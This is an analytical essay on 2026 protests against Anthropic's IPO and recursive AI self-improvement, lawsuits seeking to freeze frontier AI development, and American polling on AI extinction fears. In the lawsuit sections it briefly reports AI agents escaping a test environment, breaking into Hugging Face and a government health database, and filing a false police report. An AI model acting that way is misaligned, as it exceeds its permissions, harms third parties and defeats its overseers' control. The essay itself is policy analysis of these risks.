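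The exemption for safety research would be harder to police, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant. Existing safeguards against hacking are mainly meant to stop customers, but a ban on RSI would have to restrain the company that trains the model, which could make a copy without the safeguards.

Ban RSI says its proposal would keep AI progress from speeding up but would not slow it below the current rate. Companies could therefore still reach superintelligence, at a pace the campaign calls "brisk". The campaign would prefer a full, coordinated pause, and wants one before AI becomes superhuman if researchers still do not know how to align it. It regards the ban on RSI as a "bare minimum" that should be easier to agree on. Asking for the ban first is sensible, but that step alone would give someone who fears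 for their children's lives only a delay. The delay would be worth having if researchers used it to solve the alignment problem, or governments used it to negotiate.

When asked about China, the campaigners answer that somebody has to go first and that China can steal American progress anyway, citing a start-up that broke into Anthropic's internal messages in only 12 hours. Poor security is a good reason to slow down until the companies can protect their work. But it does not show that China would follow an American ban, and a rival that stole a model could use it for the research that American companies had given up.

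### Page 32

People marched in San Francisco and other cities again on 14 November. Five days later, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in the largest public offering ever. Ban RSI called a rally for eleven o'clock that morning outside the company's headquarters on Howard Street. In the calendar entry, it asked people to bring one other person and a sign that said "PAGE 32".

Ban RSI's *Their IPO. Our lives* collects quotations from Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. On page 32, Anthropic said that people, including some within the company, had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that these risks would increase as AI took over more of AI research. On page 7, it described the same process as one of its most significant strengths, writing that each version of Claude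 "assists in building the next". On page 193, it said that using AI to build more capable AI could be a "considerable safety risk", and that it was considering changes to its safety policy to keep humans in control.

In the amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic also admitted that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, although it based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

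These passages helped the protesters because nobody could accuse them of inventing the danger. But page 32 is weaker evidence than they made it look. American companies list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because shareholders can sue over an omission. In the passage that Ban RSI quotes, Anthropic did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was, and reported only that people, including some inside the company, had raised concerns. Page 7 is stronger evidence, because Anthropic had no legal reason to boast about RSI. It was asking investors to fund the process that it said could make the danger worse.

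*S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) calls the capability for disaster "part of the selling point". This seems unfair to the investors, who were presumably paying for fast progress and growing revenue. Ban RSI's own figures, taken from the prospectus, show revenue rising from $41 million in 2023 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

More than 100 people protested on Howard Street. David Krueger and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, spoke. Hand-painted signs read "Don't invest in extinction" and "In a race off a cliff, no one wins". The headline of AFP's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) came from the protesters. The day before, Combs (2026) had reported in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* that a petition against Anthropic's share sale made the same appeal on behalf of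 families.

The protesters had different aims. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) mentions worries about a stock market bubble alongside the fear that companies were doing their research with models they could not control. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, argued that governments should step in when companies themselves admit that their products could endanger lives.

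By half past two most of the crowd had gone home. Several of the remaining protesters blocked the front doors, and police arrested four people, including Reichstadter. Officers then formed a wall in front of the entrance while Stop AI supporters paced around the building with signs. A police lieutenant told Pho that the four would get a ticket and a court date and then be released.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the protest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Draws San Francisco Protest Over Human Control of AI* (2026), the shares sold at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $2 trillion. Anthropic expected to raise about $105 billion from the offering and a private sale of stock, much of it for computing. Ban RSI had the more modest aim of keeping the day's news from being entirely about profits. It at least partly succeeded, and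 afterwards listed coverage by The Guardian, The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and CNBC. Four days after the protest, Elliot Callender was publishing updates on his hunger strike outside Anthropic. At the end of the month the company delayed training its next model, but nothing connects that decision with the rally.

### Anthropic's case for continuing

Anthropic still says publicly that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and that people make the important judgements. This is a reason not to panic, but it hardly answers campaigners who want to act before people lose that role.

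Some Anthropic employees had asked whether the company should stop training better models even without a guarantee that its competitors would do the same. The journalist Jasmine Sun reported in The New York Times that Amodei rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists. By her account, he told them that Anthropic could pace itself without harming its position, that it had to keep winning to keep the world safe, and that its competitors would carry on if it stopped. *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes the passage.

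Raemon, one of the protesters, tried to state Anthropic's strategy fairly before rejecting it. *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (Raemon, 2026) describes the strategy as he understood it from conversations with employees. Anthropic would race to the most capable system that people can still align, stop there, and use that system to improve the world's position, rather than try to align an enormously powerful superintelligence. Raemon thought this might conceivably work. He also believed that Amodei had real convictions and took the risk of losing control seriously but considered it manageable.

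His two main concerns were that Anthropic underestimated how hard alignment is and overestimated its own ability to find the edge and stop in time. Start-up founders tend to be too optimistic about their plans. He thought this was normally acceptable, because even a company that fails at its plan often achieves something valuable, but he did not think a mistake of that size was acceptable here. The second concern is more damaging, because if Anthropic did reach the edge, it would have to give up its lead just when another step looked most valuable, and it now has public shareholders to answer to.

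A reader asked how Raemon hoped to persuade outsiders without evidence that Claude models in particular were misaligned, since the worst known behaviour was that of an OpenAI model. This is a reasonable point in Anthropic's favour if somebody is going to build these systems anyway, but it is a weaker argument against a ban that would also bind OpenAI.

Amodei's warning about competitors has the same limitation. It is a good reason for Anthropic not to stop alone, but Ban RSI was not asking for that. It wanted Anthropic to announce a plan to refrain from RSI and to urge other companies to follow, or lobby for a law. Raemon complained that Anthropic had instead supported rules far too weak to make the world safe. Amodei's call for a slowdown in September went some way towards what the protesters wanted, but Anthropic has not asked any government to ban RSI.

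Raemon's impression was that OpenAI would be less committed to recursive self-improvement if Anthropic were less committed to it. He gives no proof, but when a company advertises self-improvement to investors as one of its greatest strengths, its rivals have an obvious reason to copy it.

### Pension funds in New York

Several dozen people protested Anthropic's IPO in Times Square while Amodei and his colleagues rang the opening bell inside Nasdaq. "Anthropic poses a threat to us," said James Inniss of New York Communities for Change, "not Terminator-Skynet-style, even though that might be true, but pension fund-style". *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) describes speeches about health care, jobs, surveillance and the environment.

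Inniss was worried about a bubble. Many pension funds buy a company's shares automatically when it joins a stock index, whatever the price. If Anthropic's shares later collapsed, early investors might already have sold, and teachers and firefighters would bear the loss through their retirement savings. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes organisers making this argument.

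The protesters also talked about deaths, though mostly not their own. Aber Kawas, a newly elected state senator, spoke about the role of Anthropic's AI in a strike that killed schoolchildren in the war against Iran (Pak, 2026, *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square*). One protester who expected to go to jail that day accused AI companies of profiting from atrocities by the military and immigration officers. Police arrested four people who sat down at the entrance.

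In San Francisco, Bryce Rogers of the group Resisting Automated Disempowerment came closest to expressing fear for his own life. He said that while he had been planning the next chapters of his life, "these oligarchs" had been negotiating with the publisher. He had read METR's report on Anthropic, which left him with more questions than answers.

Both crowds used the word "freeze", but many of the New York demands would make sense only if AI development continued. Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’* (2026) quotes a call for leaders who would give workers bargaining power over AI and "ensure everyone shares in the wealth it creates", but a share of that wealth would be no use to someone who expects AI to kill everyone.

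The two groups also seem to disagree about the technology. People who call AI a bubble usually think the companies have promised more than they can deliver, whereas the protesters on Howard Street feared that the companies would succeed. Both could be right, since internet shares crashed in 2000 and the internet still went on to transform the economy. But a crash would probably slow AI research by cutting its funding, so although Inniss dreaded a crash for pensioners, it could give Reichstadter's children a few more years.

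### Do allies strengthen the demand?

David Krueger wants a "broad anti-AI coalition", and in early March he tried to build one at a protest over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. About three dozen people had come to object to surveillance and autonomous weapons. Krueger told them that AI "will kill everybody", or else take away everyone's power and leave them to die slowly. Platformer's reporter found that most of the protesters used AI regularly and several were devoted to Claude, and wondered whether there was a coalition at all.

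The turnouts of 2026 give little support to the argument that allies bring larger crowds. In San Francisco, the broad "Freeze AI Now" rally drew two dozen people, while the narrower protest against recursive self-improvement (RSI) drew more than 100. In Britain, Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug brought hundreds to a march through London on 5 December, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, stolen copyright, discrimination and environmental damage as grievances but does not mention extinction. Two weeks earlier, around 1,000 people had attended a PauseAI rally for a moratorium on advanced AI, about three times as many as had marched in London in February. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives both figures.

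These comparisons are rough because the October rally in San Francisco was one of many and took place on an ordinary Tuesday, while the November one coincided with a famous company's stock market debut. Still, they suggest that a specific fear of extinction does not keep people away.

Allies are more useful for legislation. A member of Congress who hears from unions, climate groups and frightened parents has more reason to act than one who hears only from the parents. But Congress could satisfy most of the October crowd with rules on data centres, jobs and privacy, and the unions would be right to count that as a victory. The companies could then carry on with RSI, and the people who feared for their lives would have lost their allies. They can reduce this risk by agreeing on the demand with their allies beforehand, as the organisers of the London march in February did. It is hard to ask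 allies to insist on a ban on RSI, however, because a ban would do nothing for a pensioner, an artist or a town with a data centre.

Tadepalli thought the survival demand had become blurred for a different reason. He had taken part in the November protest and found it encouraging, especially as the organisers had planned it only a couple of days in advance, but he thought it was "way too friendly to Anthropic" and feared that it would look like a family squabble to a reporter. Some signs were jokes that only insiders would understand, such as "What did METR see?". Another, aimed at Anthropic, read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". When one speaker shouted "shut it down!" and the crowd cheered, the speaker grabbed the microphone again to explain that "it" meant recursive self-improvement (RSI).

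He attributed this to friendship, since many protesters know and like people who work at Anthropic. He had helped to organise a strike by graduate students at the University of California in 2022, when most of the students also liked their supervisors. The organisers did not soften their message, and the professors he spoke to understood that the dispute was not personal. His comparison is persuasive about employees who already agree with the protesters, but less so about the speaker's correction, which was accurate because Ban RSI does not want to shut Anthropic down. If a crowd cheers for more than the official demand, its members need to settle that disagreement among themselves.

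The campaign chose a different audience for its next rally, on 7 December, at the California State Capitol in Sacramento.

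## Asking courts to stop the research

In a lawsuit, a single judge can order a company to stop doing something, even if the order is unpopular, while a bill needs a majority of legislators. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits asked a court in San Francisco for such an order against five AI companies. Before a judge considers whether AI is dangerous, the plaintiffs have to show that they are entitled to sue.

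### Can a frightened parent sue?

Standing is the right to bring a lawsuit. In the American federal courts it has three requirements, which the Supreme Court set out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992):

1. The plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury, or will suffer one imminently.
2. The defendant's conduct causes the injury.
3. A court order would probably remedy it.

Suppose Guido Reichstadter sued Anthropic in federal court because he thinks its research will kill his children. Death is a concrete injury, so his first difficulty would be showing that it is imminent. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court said a future injury must be "certainly impending", though it has also accepted a substantial risk of injury.

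Even a small risk of harm can be enough to let people sue. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The rule gave each person a lifetime risk of skin cancer of about 1 in 200,000, so two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would probably get it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, which is more than 20,000 times as high. But the cancer figure came from a statistical analysis that a judge could examine, whereas Hubinger's is a personal judgement. Judges will tend to call the injury speculative if they have no number they can check.

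Reichstadter would also share the risk with eight billion other people. Judges leave general complaints about how a country is run to its legislature, and a danger to the whole world looks much like one. If anyone could sue over it, millions of people could bring the same case and get different rulings. The Supreme Court held in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) that a widely shared harm can still be grounds to sue if it is concrete, so the number of victims alone would not defeat Reichstadter's case. Still, a man who fears that the factory next door will explode has an easier case than one who fears an explosion that would kill everyone. Judges' caution about shared harms makes sense for an abstract grievance, such as a government ignoring its own rules, but much less sense for people's deaths.

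Anthropic could respond to the last two requirements with the industry's usual excuse that a rival might build the fatal system first. It could argue that an order against Anthropic alone would therefore leave Reichstadter's children in about the same danger.

### The suits to stop the Large Hadron Collider

People have already asked courts to stop research that they thought would destroy the Earth. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator under the French-Swiss border, first circulated a beam in September 2008. A few people feared that its collisions would create microscopic black holes that would swallow the planet, or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might turn ordinary matter into more strangelets.

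In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy and others in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider until the government had studied the danger. They relied on a law that requires an environmental study before any "major federal action". Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case, *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, that September without deciding whether the collider was safe. She ruled that it was not a major federal action, because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control the project, so she had no jurisdiction.

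An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, this time because Wagner lacked standing. He had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", and the judges said a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury. They added that CERN, the European physics organisation, had built and operated the collider, so if it destroyed the Earth, American officials' failure to write a report would not be the cause.

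The German case was about the right to life, which the country's constitution requires the state to protect. A German citizen living in Zurich wanted the government to use its position in CERN to stop the experiments. In February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear the complaint because it did not explain coherently how the experiments would cause the damage, and general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. The judges said that even a complainant who feared the destruction of the Earth had to show some conceivable connection between it and the experiments, because otherwise people could block any research by inventing a suitable warning.

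That is a good answer to anyone who thinks, as one of Ben Goertzel's critics did in 2010, that a tiny chance of killing everyone is reason enough to stop the research. The collider cases also resemble a suit against AGI in that the plaintiffs fear a catastrophe nobody has observed, and everyone shares the risk.

But the evidence about superintelligence is quite different from the evidence about the collider. CERN's physicists had a strong argument that the collider was safe, because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. No similar natural experiment exists for superintelligence, and several of the people trying to build it say that it might kill everyone. AI agents have also broken out of a test environment, which helps to show the kind of connection the German judges wanted, though it does not show that the result would be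 extinction.

Causation is also easier to show against an AI company, because the company trains its own models, whereas the American officials in Wagner's case did not run the collider. The remedy is harder, because many groups are trying to build AGI and stopping one would leave the others, whereas switching off one collider would have ended the danger its critics feared.

### P.M. v. OpenAI

On 28 June 2023, 16 people who gave only their initials brought a class action against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in federal court in San Francisco. Their main complaint in *P.M. v. OpenAI* was that the companies had taken personal information from the internet to train AI models, and they estimated the damages at $3 billion. They also accused OpenAI of risking "civilizational collapse". They asked for a temporary freeze on commercial development until the companies added safeguards, including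 some that would stop the technology from surpassing human intelligence and harming people.

In the privacy claims, the plaintiffs alleged a more personal injury than fear of extinction. But a remedy has to fit the injury. A judge might order a company to delete someone's data or pay for it, but it is hard to see how losing that data would justify an order to halt research on superintelligence.

The court never ruled on this, because the plaintiffs withdrew the case that September. Other lawyers had just filed a very similar one, *Cousart v. OpenAI*. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed it in May 2024 because so much of the complaint was irrelevant to the legal claims, and he told the plaintiffs that they were in a court of law, not at a town hall meeting. He gave them permission to try again.

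### The November 2026 suit

The four non-profits suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division centred their case on the danger itself. They are Public Citizen, an old consumer group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Alliance for Secure AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, which shares its name with the organiser of the "Freeze AI Now" rallies. No individual is a plaintiff, so nobody is suing as a parent.

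Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says the companies see "intolerably high odds" of extreme devastation, including the death of "literally every human being on the planet". It supports this mostly with the companies' own words. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Google DeepMind published a paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

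These statements are useful in court because a plaintiff can generally use a defendant's own words as evidence against it. But they prove less than the plaintiffs suggest, because Amodei's phrase could cover many disasters that leave most people alive, and a company can say a harm is possible without claiming that it is likely.

The plaintiffs also describe harm that has already happened. They say that AI agents got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission, tried to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Such incidents are easier to prove than a forecast. But the agents in these examples came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the incidents are weaker evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX.

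The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", as JD Supra quotes it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they say are unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement (RSI) of AI systems;
- developing AGI or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
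- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Under this law, a plaintiff can sue over a business practice that breaks some other law. That works well for hacking, which is already a crime, but no California statute forbids developing AGI. The plaintiffs therefore also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains this as harm to public health and enjoyment. Nuisance law suits a shared danger better than standing does, because a public nuisance by definition affects a whole community. But judges have mostly applied it to problems such as polluted water or blocked roads, and they would have to extend it a long way to cover AGI, which nobody has built yet.

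The plaintiffs want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had when the suit was filed. The other would stop them from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable systems without human control. People could keep using today's models, which may be why the Alliance for Secure AI joined the suit after asking for something "more measured" than the Sanders and Casar bill.

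Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed an answer and no court had ruled.

### Lost money or property

Until 2004 anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf, even if they had not been harmed, and some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

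In a brief for an earlier case, which HackerNoon republished, OpenAI's lawyers quoted the California Supreme Court's statement that standing under this law is "substantially narrower" than federal standing. They also cited a decision that a risk of future costs was not enough to sue. A father who only fears for his children's lives therefore cannot sue under this law, however good his reasons, because he has not lost money or property.

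The non-profits try to meet the requirement by pointing to their own spending. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted the same argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time opposing an insurer's policy, in an opinion by Justice Evans (*California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*). *Justice Evans's first opinion for the court broadens UCL standing* (At the Lectern, 2023) quotes the conditions. The organisation must have a "bona fide, preexisting mission" that the practice threatens, and must have spent the money in response. Money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it does not count.

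The companies will probably dispute whether the plaintiffs' work was "preexisting". The coalition behind the "Freeze AI Now" rallies launched only in August 2026. If the Irreplaceable Education Fund is equally new and exists mainly to oppose AI, the companies can argue that opposing AI is its ordinary work. Public Citizen, founded in 1971, should find it easier to show that its staff dropped other work. One plaintiff with standing would probably be enough to keep the case going.

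Suing in a state court also helps the charity, because the same argument would be much weaker in a federal court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court said that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". It is strange that a charity can sue over human extinction because it reassigned some employees, when a parent who fears for a child's life cannot. But without the charity's evidence of what it spent, a judge might never consider the danger.

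### Would a judge order a halt?

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the plaintiffs' evidence of safety problems increasingly persuasive, but thinks they will have a much harder time justifying the order. He objects that they treat incomplete understanding of AI systems as if it meant nobody could control them. People cannot fully predict how aircraft or medicines will behave either, but they manage the risk with tests and monitoring. The comparison helps the plaintiffs in one respect, because regulators must approve aircraft and medicines before the public uses them, and no American regulator does this for AI models.

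The best legal argument for a halt is that money could not repair the damage. Judges normally prefer to make a defendant pay after harm occurs, but payment cannot compensate people who have been killed. Even after a smaller catastrophe, there might not be enough money to compensate the victims. The plaintiffs cite Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

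A single order would also bind all five companies, so none of them would have to trust the others to stop. It would not bind Chinese companies or American companies outside the lawsuit, and it could push researchers and investors towards those companies.

Judges may also think the decision is not theirs to make. California courts can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to settle complex economic policy, and a freeze on the country's leading AI companies would do that. The companies could point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, in which OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to outside safety checks. The accord has no mandatory timetable and no penalties, so the plaintiffs can reply that nobody is regulating the companies.

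A judge who ordered companies to stop developing more capable AI would have to define "more capable". A new model might be better at chemistry but worse at law, or equally capable at half the price. A judge can punish companies for disobeying an order only if it is clear what the order forbids, so this one would need a list of tests and someone to run them.

### Lawsuits by the states

State attorneys general avoid most problems with standing because the law authorises them to sue on the public's behalf. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI under the same Unfair Competition Law over the July attack on Hugging Face, and does not need to show that he lost money.

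Bonta, the California Attorney General, avoids the subject of extinction in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He complains that talk of the attack has evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. He says the attack happened because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. That is much easier to prove than a risk of extinction, because he has to show only that the company was careless. The case could also end with OpenAI building a better test environment and continuing to work towards AGI.

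The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, mainly over harm to users. In September, Florida asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models, and it says it resumed on 1 October. Claims Journal reported in mid-November that Florida's motion was still pending. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want the court to bar self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

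The eight states are asking for something close to what Ban RSI wants, but their evidence is not about research on self-improvement. They face the same difficulty as the plaintiffs in *P.M. v. OpenAI*, because a judge who finds that a chatbot encouraged self-harm could order changes to the chatbot without restricting that research. An attorney general who wanted to stop the research would do better to sue over it directly, and would have to persuade voters that the lawsuit was a good use of public money.

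### Extinction as evidence

Fear of extinction also came up in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's non-profit origins. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred Stuart Russell from telling the jury about extinction or catastrophe. The jurors could decide what OpenAI had promised Musk without knowing whether its products were that dangerous, and a warning from an eminent scientist could easily have affected their view of the company. In May 2026 they rejected Musk's claims because he had waited too long to sue, according to ArcaMax.

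The ruling does not mean that judges regard the fear as unscientific. A San Francisco jury heard Russell testify at Wynd Kaufmyn's trial, where her defence depended on the danger. The four non-profits should be able to use similar evidence, because their case is about the danger. A judge normally decides claims under the Unfair Competition Law without a jury, so there would also be less concern about frightening anyone. Russell would still have to explain why a catastrophe was likely enough to justify a halt, and the companies could call experts who disagree.

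### Sued for wanting to slow down

On 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman agreed, four paying subscribers who objected to a slowdown sued AI companies in federal court (Tanaka, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact*). They claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

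Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If car makers secretly agreed to stop improving their engines, drivers would pay the same for worse cars, and the subscribers make a similar argument about chatbots. They can also establish standing more easily than people who fear extinction, because a customer who pays $20 a month and gets a worse product has lost money, and a court can order a refund.

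The weak point of these antitrust claims is proving that an agreement exists. Several chief executives have publicly said that slowing down would be wise, but companies can share that opinion, and even act on it, without agreeing to anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. The companies may also ask Congress together for a pause, because competitors are allowed to lobby jointly for a law that would restrict them all.

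The suit is a more serious problem for the conditional pause that Michaël Trazzi and the marchers want. If every company publicly promised to halt once the others agreed to, that would look much more like an agreement between competitors. The companies could argue that the pause was reasonable because it protected human life, but American courts have been reluctant to accept safety as an excuse for restricting competition. In 1978, engineers who had agreed not to bid against one another on price argued that competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

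Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. A waiver would protect the companies if they paused voluntarily. They would not need one if Congress passed a law or a judge granted the non-profits' request, because they would be obeying an order rather than acting on an agreement among themselves.

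## How many people share the fear, and how few act on it

The marches, hunger strikes and blockades of 2025 and 2026 rarely drew more than a few hundred people at a time. Yet in September 2026, nearly three quarters of American adults told pollsters they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Many of them were probably not very afraid, because the question was easy to agree with. But even the most cautious polls imply that millions of frightened people have never joined a protest.

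### Too fast for most Americans

In a poll of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Those who thought it was too fast included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The poll had a margin of error of 2.9 points and was conducted by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago.

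The figure was almost the same in February, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and two chief executives called for a slowdown. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts it at 63%. The two polls are too different to show whether the summer's events changed opinion, because Pew counted "not sure" answers, which 16% of people gave. Among those with an opinion, 75% said "too quickly".

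For a broader picture, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026. Every one found more people negative about AI than positive. The size of the gap depended a lot on the answers people could choose from:

- Pew asked 3,488 adults in June how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Some 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned, while 37% took the middle answer.
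- Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults in May and also offered a middle answer. Again only 9% gave a positive one.
- Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults in March and asked whether AI would do more harm or more good. This time 34% chose good and 55% harm.
- Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults in October. It found 17% who called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% who called it "extremely good".

The fifth survey, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, covered 1,320 adults in June and July. Roser used only surveys that selected people at random, because panels that anyone can join can give very biased results. In one poll of such a panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3% did. The research firm YouGov, which has asked about extinction more often than most, uses a panel that people sign up for. It adjusts the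 results to match the population, but its figures still call for more caution than Pew's.

In 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries where many use AI every day tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found a similar division, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous (Ipsos, 2026). Public pressure for a worldwide treaty would therefore be weak in much of the world.

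### Concern, risk and expectation

People can think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs or misinformation rather than extinction. Pollsters have asked about extinction directly, but in very different words. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the figure of nearly three quarters. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covers a Politico poll. YouGov asked about technology in general in March. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June.

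| Poll | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | about two thirds |
| YouGov, March 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
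| The Argument, May and June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| The Argument, same poll | AI is one of their two most important issues | 6% |

Fewer people agree as the statement gets stronger. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can still be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and 35% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose "somewhat". Roser fairly concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk, but that doesn't mean they expect to die.

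Headline writers have not always distinguished seeing a risk from fearing it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the "moderate risk" answer. For what is apparently the same poll, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) uses the word "fear", and Landymore writes of terror. A person may see a moderate risk from AI without being terrified of it.

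Some of the difference in the table may be a real change over time, since the two highest figures come from after the July break-in. YouGov has asked about AI ending humanity since 2023, and its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but hardly moved among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The fear has grown and started to become partisan, which gives campaigners who were pleased to have both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice on a petition reason to worry.

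An earlier pair of questions shows how much people's answers on this subject depend on the wording. In 2023, YouGov found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, but more were concerned when the question named a particular cause, such as AI. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears extinction by AI also fears extinction. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a detailed story, such as extinction by AI, more likely than the general outcome that includes it.

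Support for stopping also depends on which alternatives a poll offers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for exactly that, but the paper adds that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the result. When Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options in September, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded that Americans want AI slowed but not stopped. A large minority wants what Stop AI and the sponsors of the Sanders and Casar bill are asking for, but the majority would probably be content with much less.

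### What people worry about more

When people compare their worries about AI, extinction usually ranks low. In YouGov's March survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about its effect on privacy, and 79% about its effect on children's development. Half as many were concerned about it ending the human race as about misinformation. Many people therefore fear for children, but they fear what a phone or a chatbot may do to them, and parents have mostly asked legislators to deal with the same harms.

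The Quinnipiac University Poll asked which was the greater concern, people using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so by themselves. Respondents chose people by 52% to 33%. A third is still a remarkable share for an idea that Ben Goertzel's readers were debating in a blog's comments 16 years earlier.

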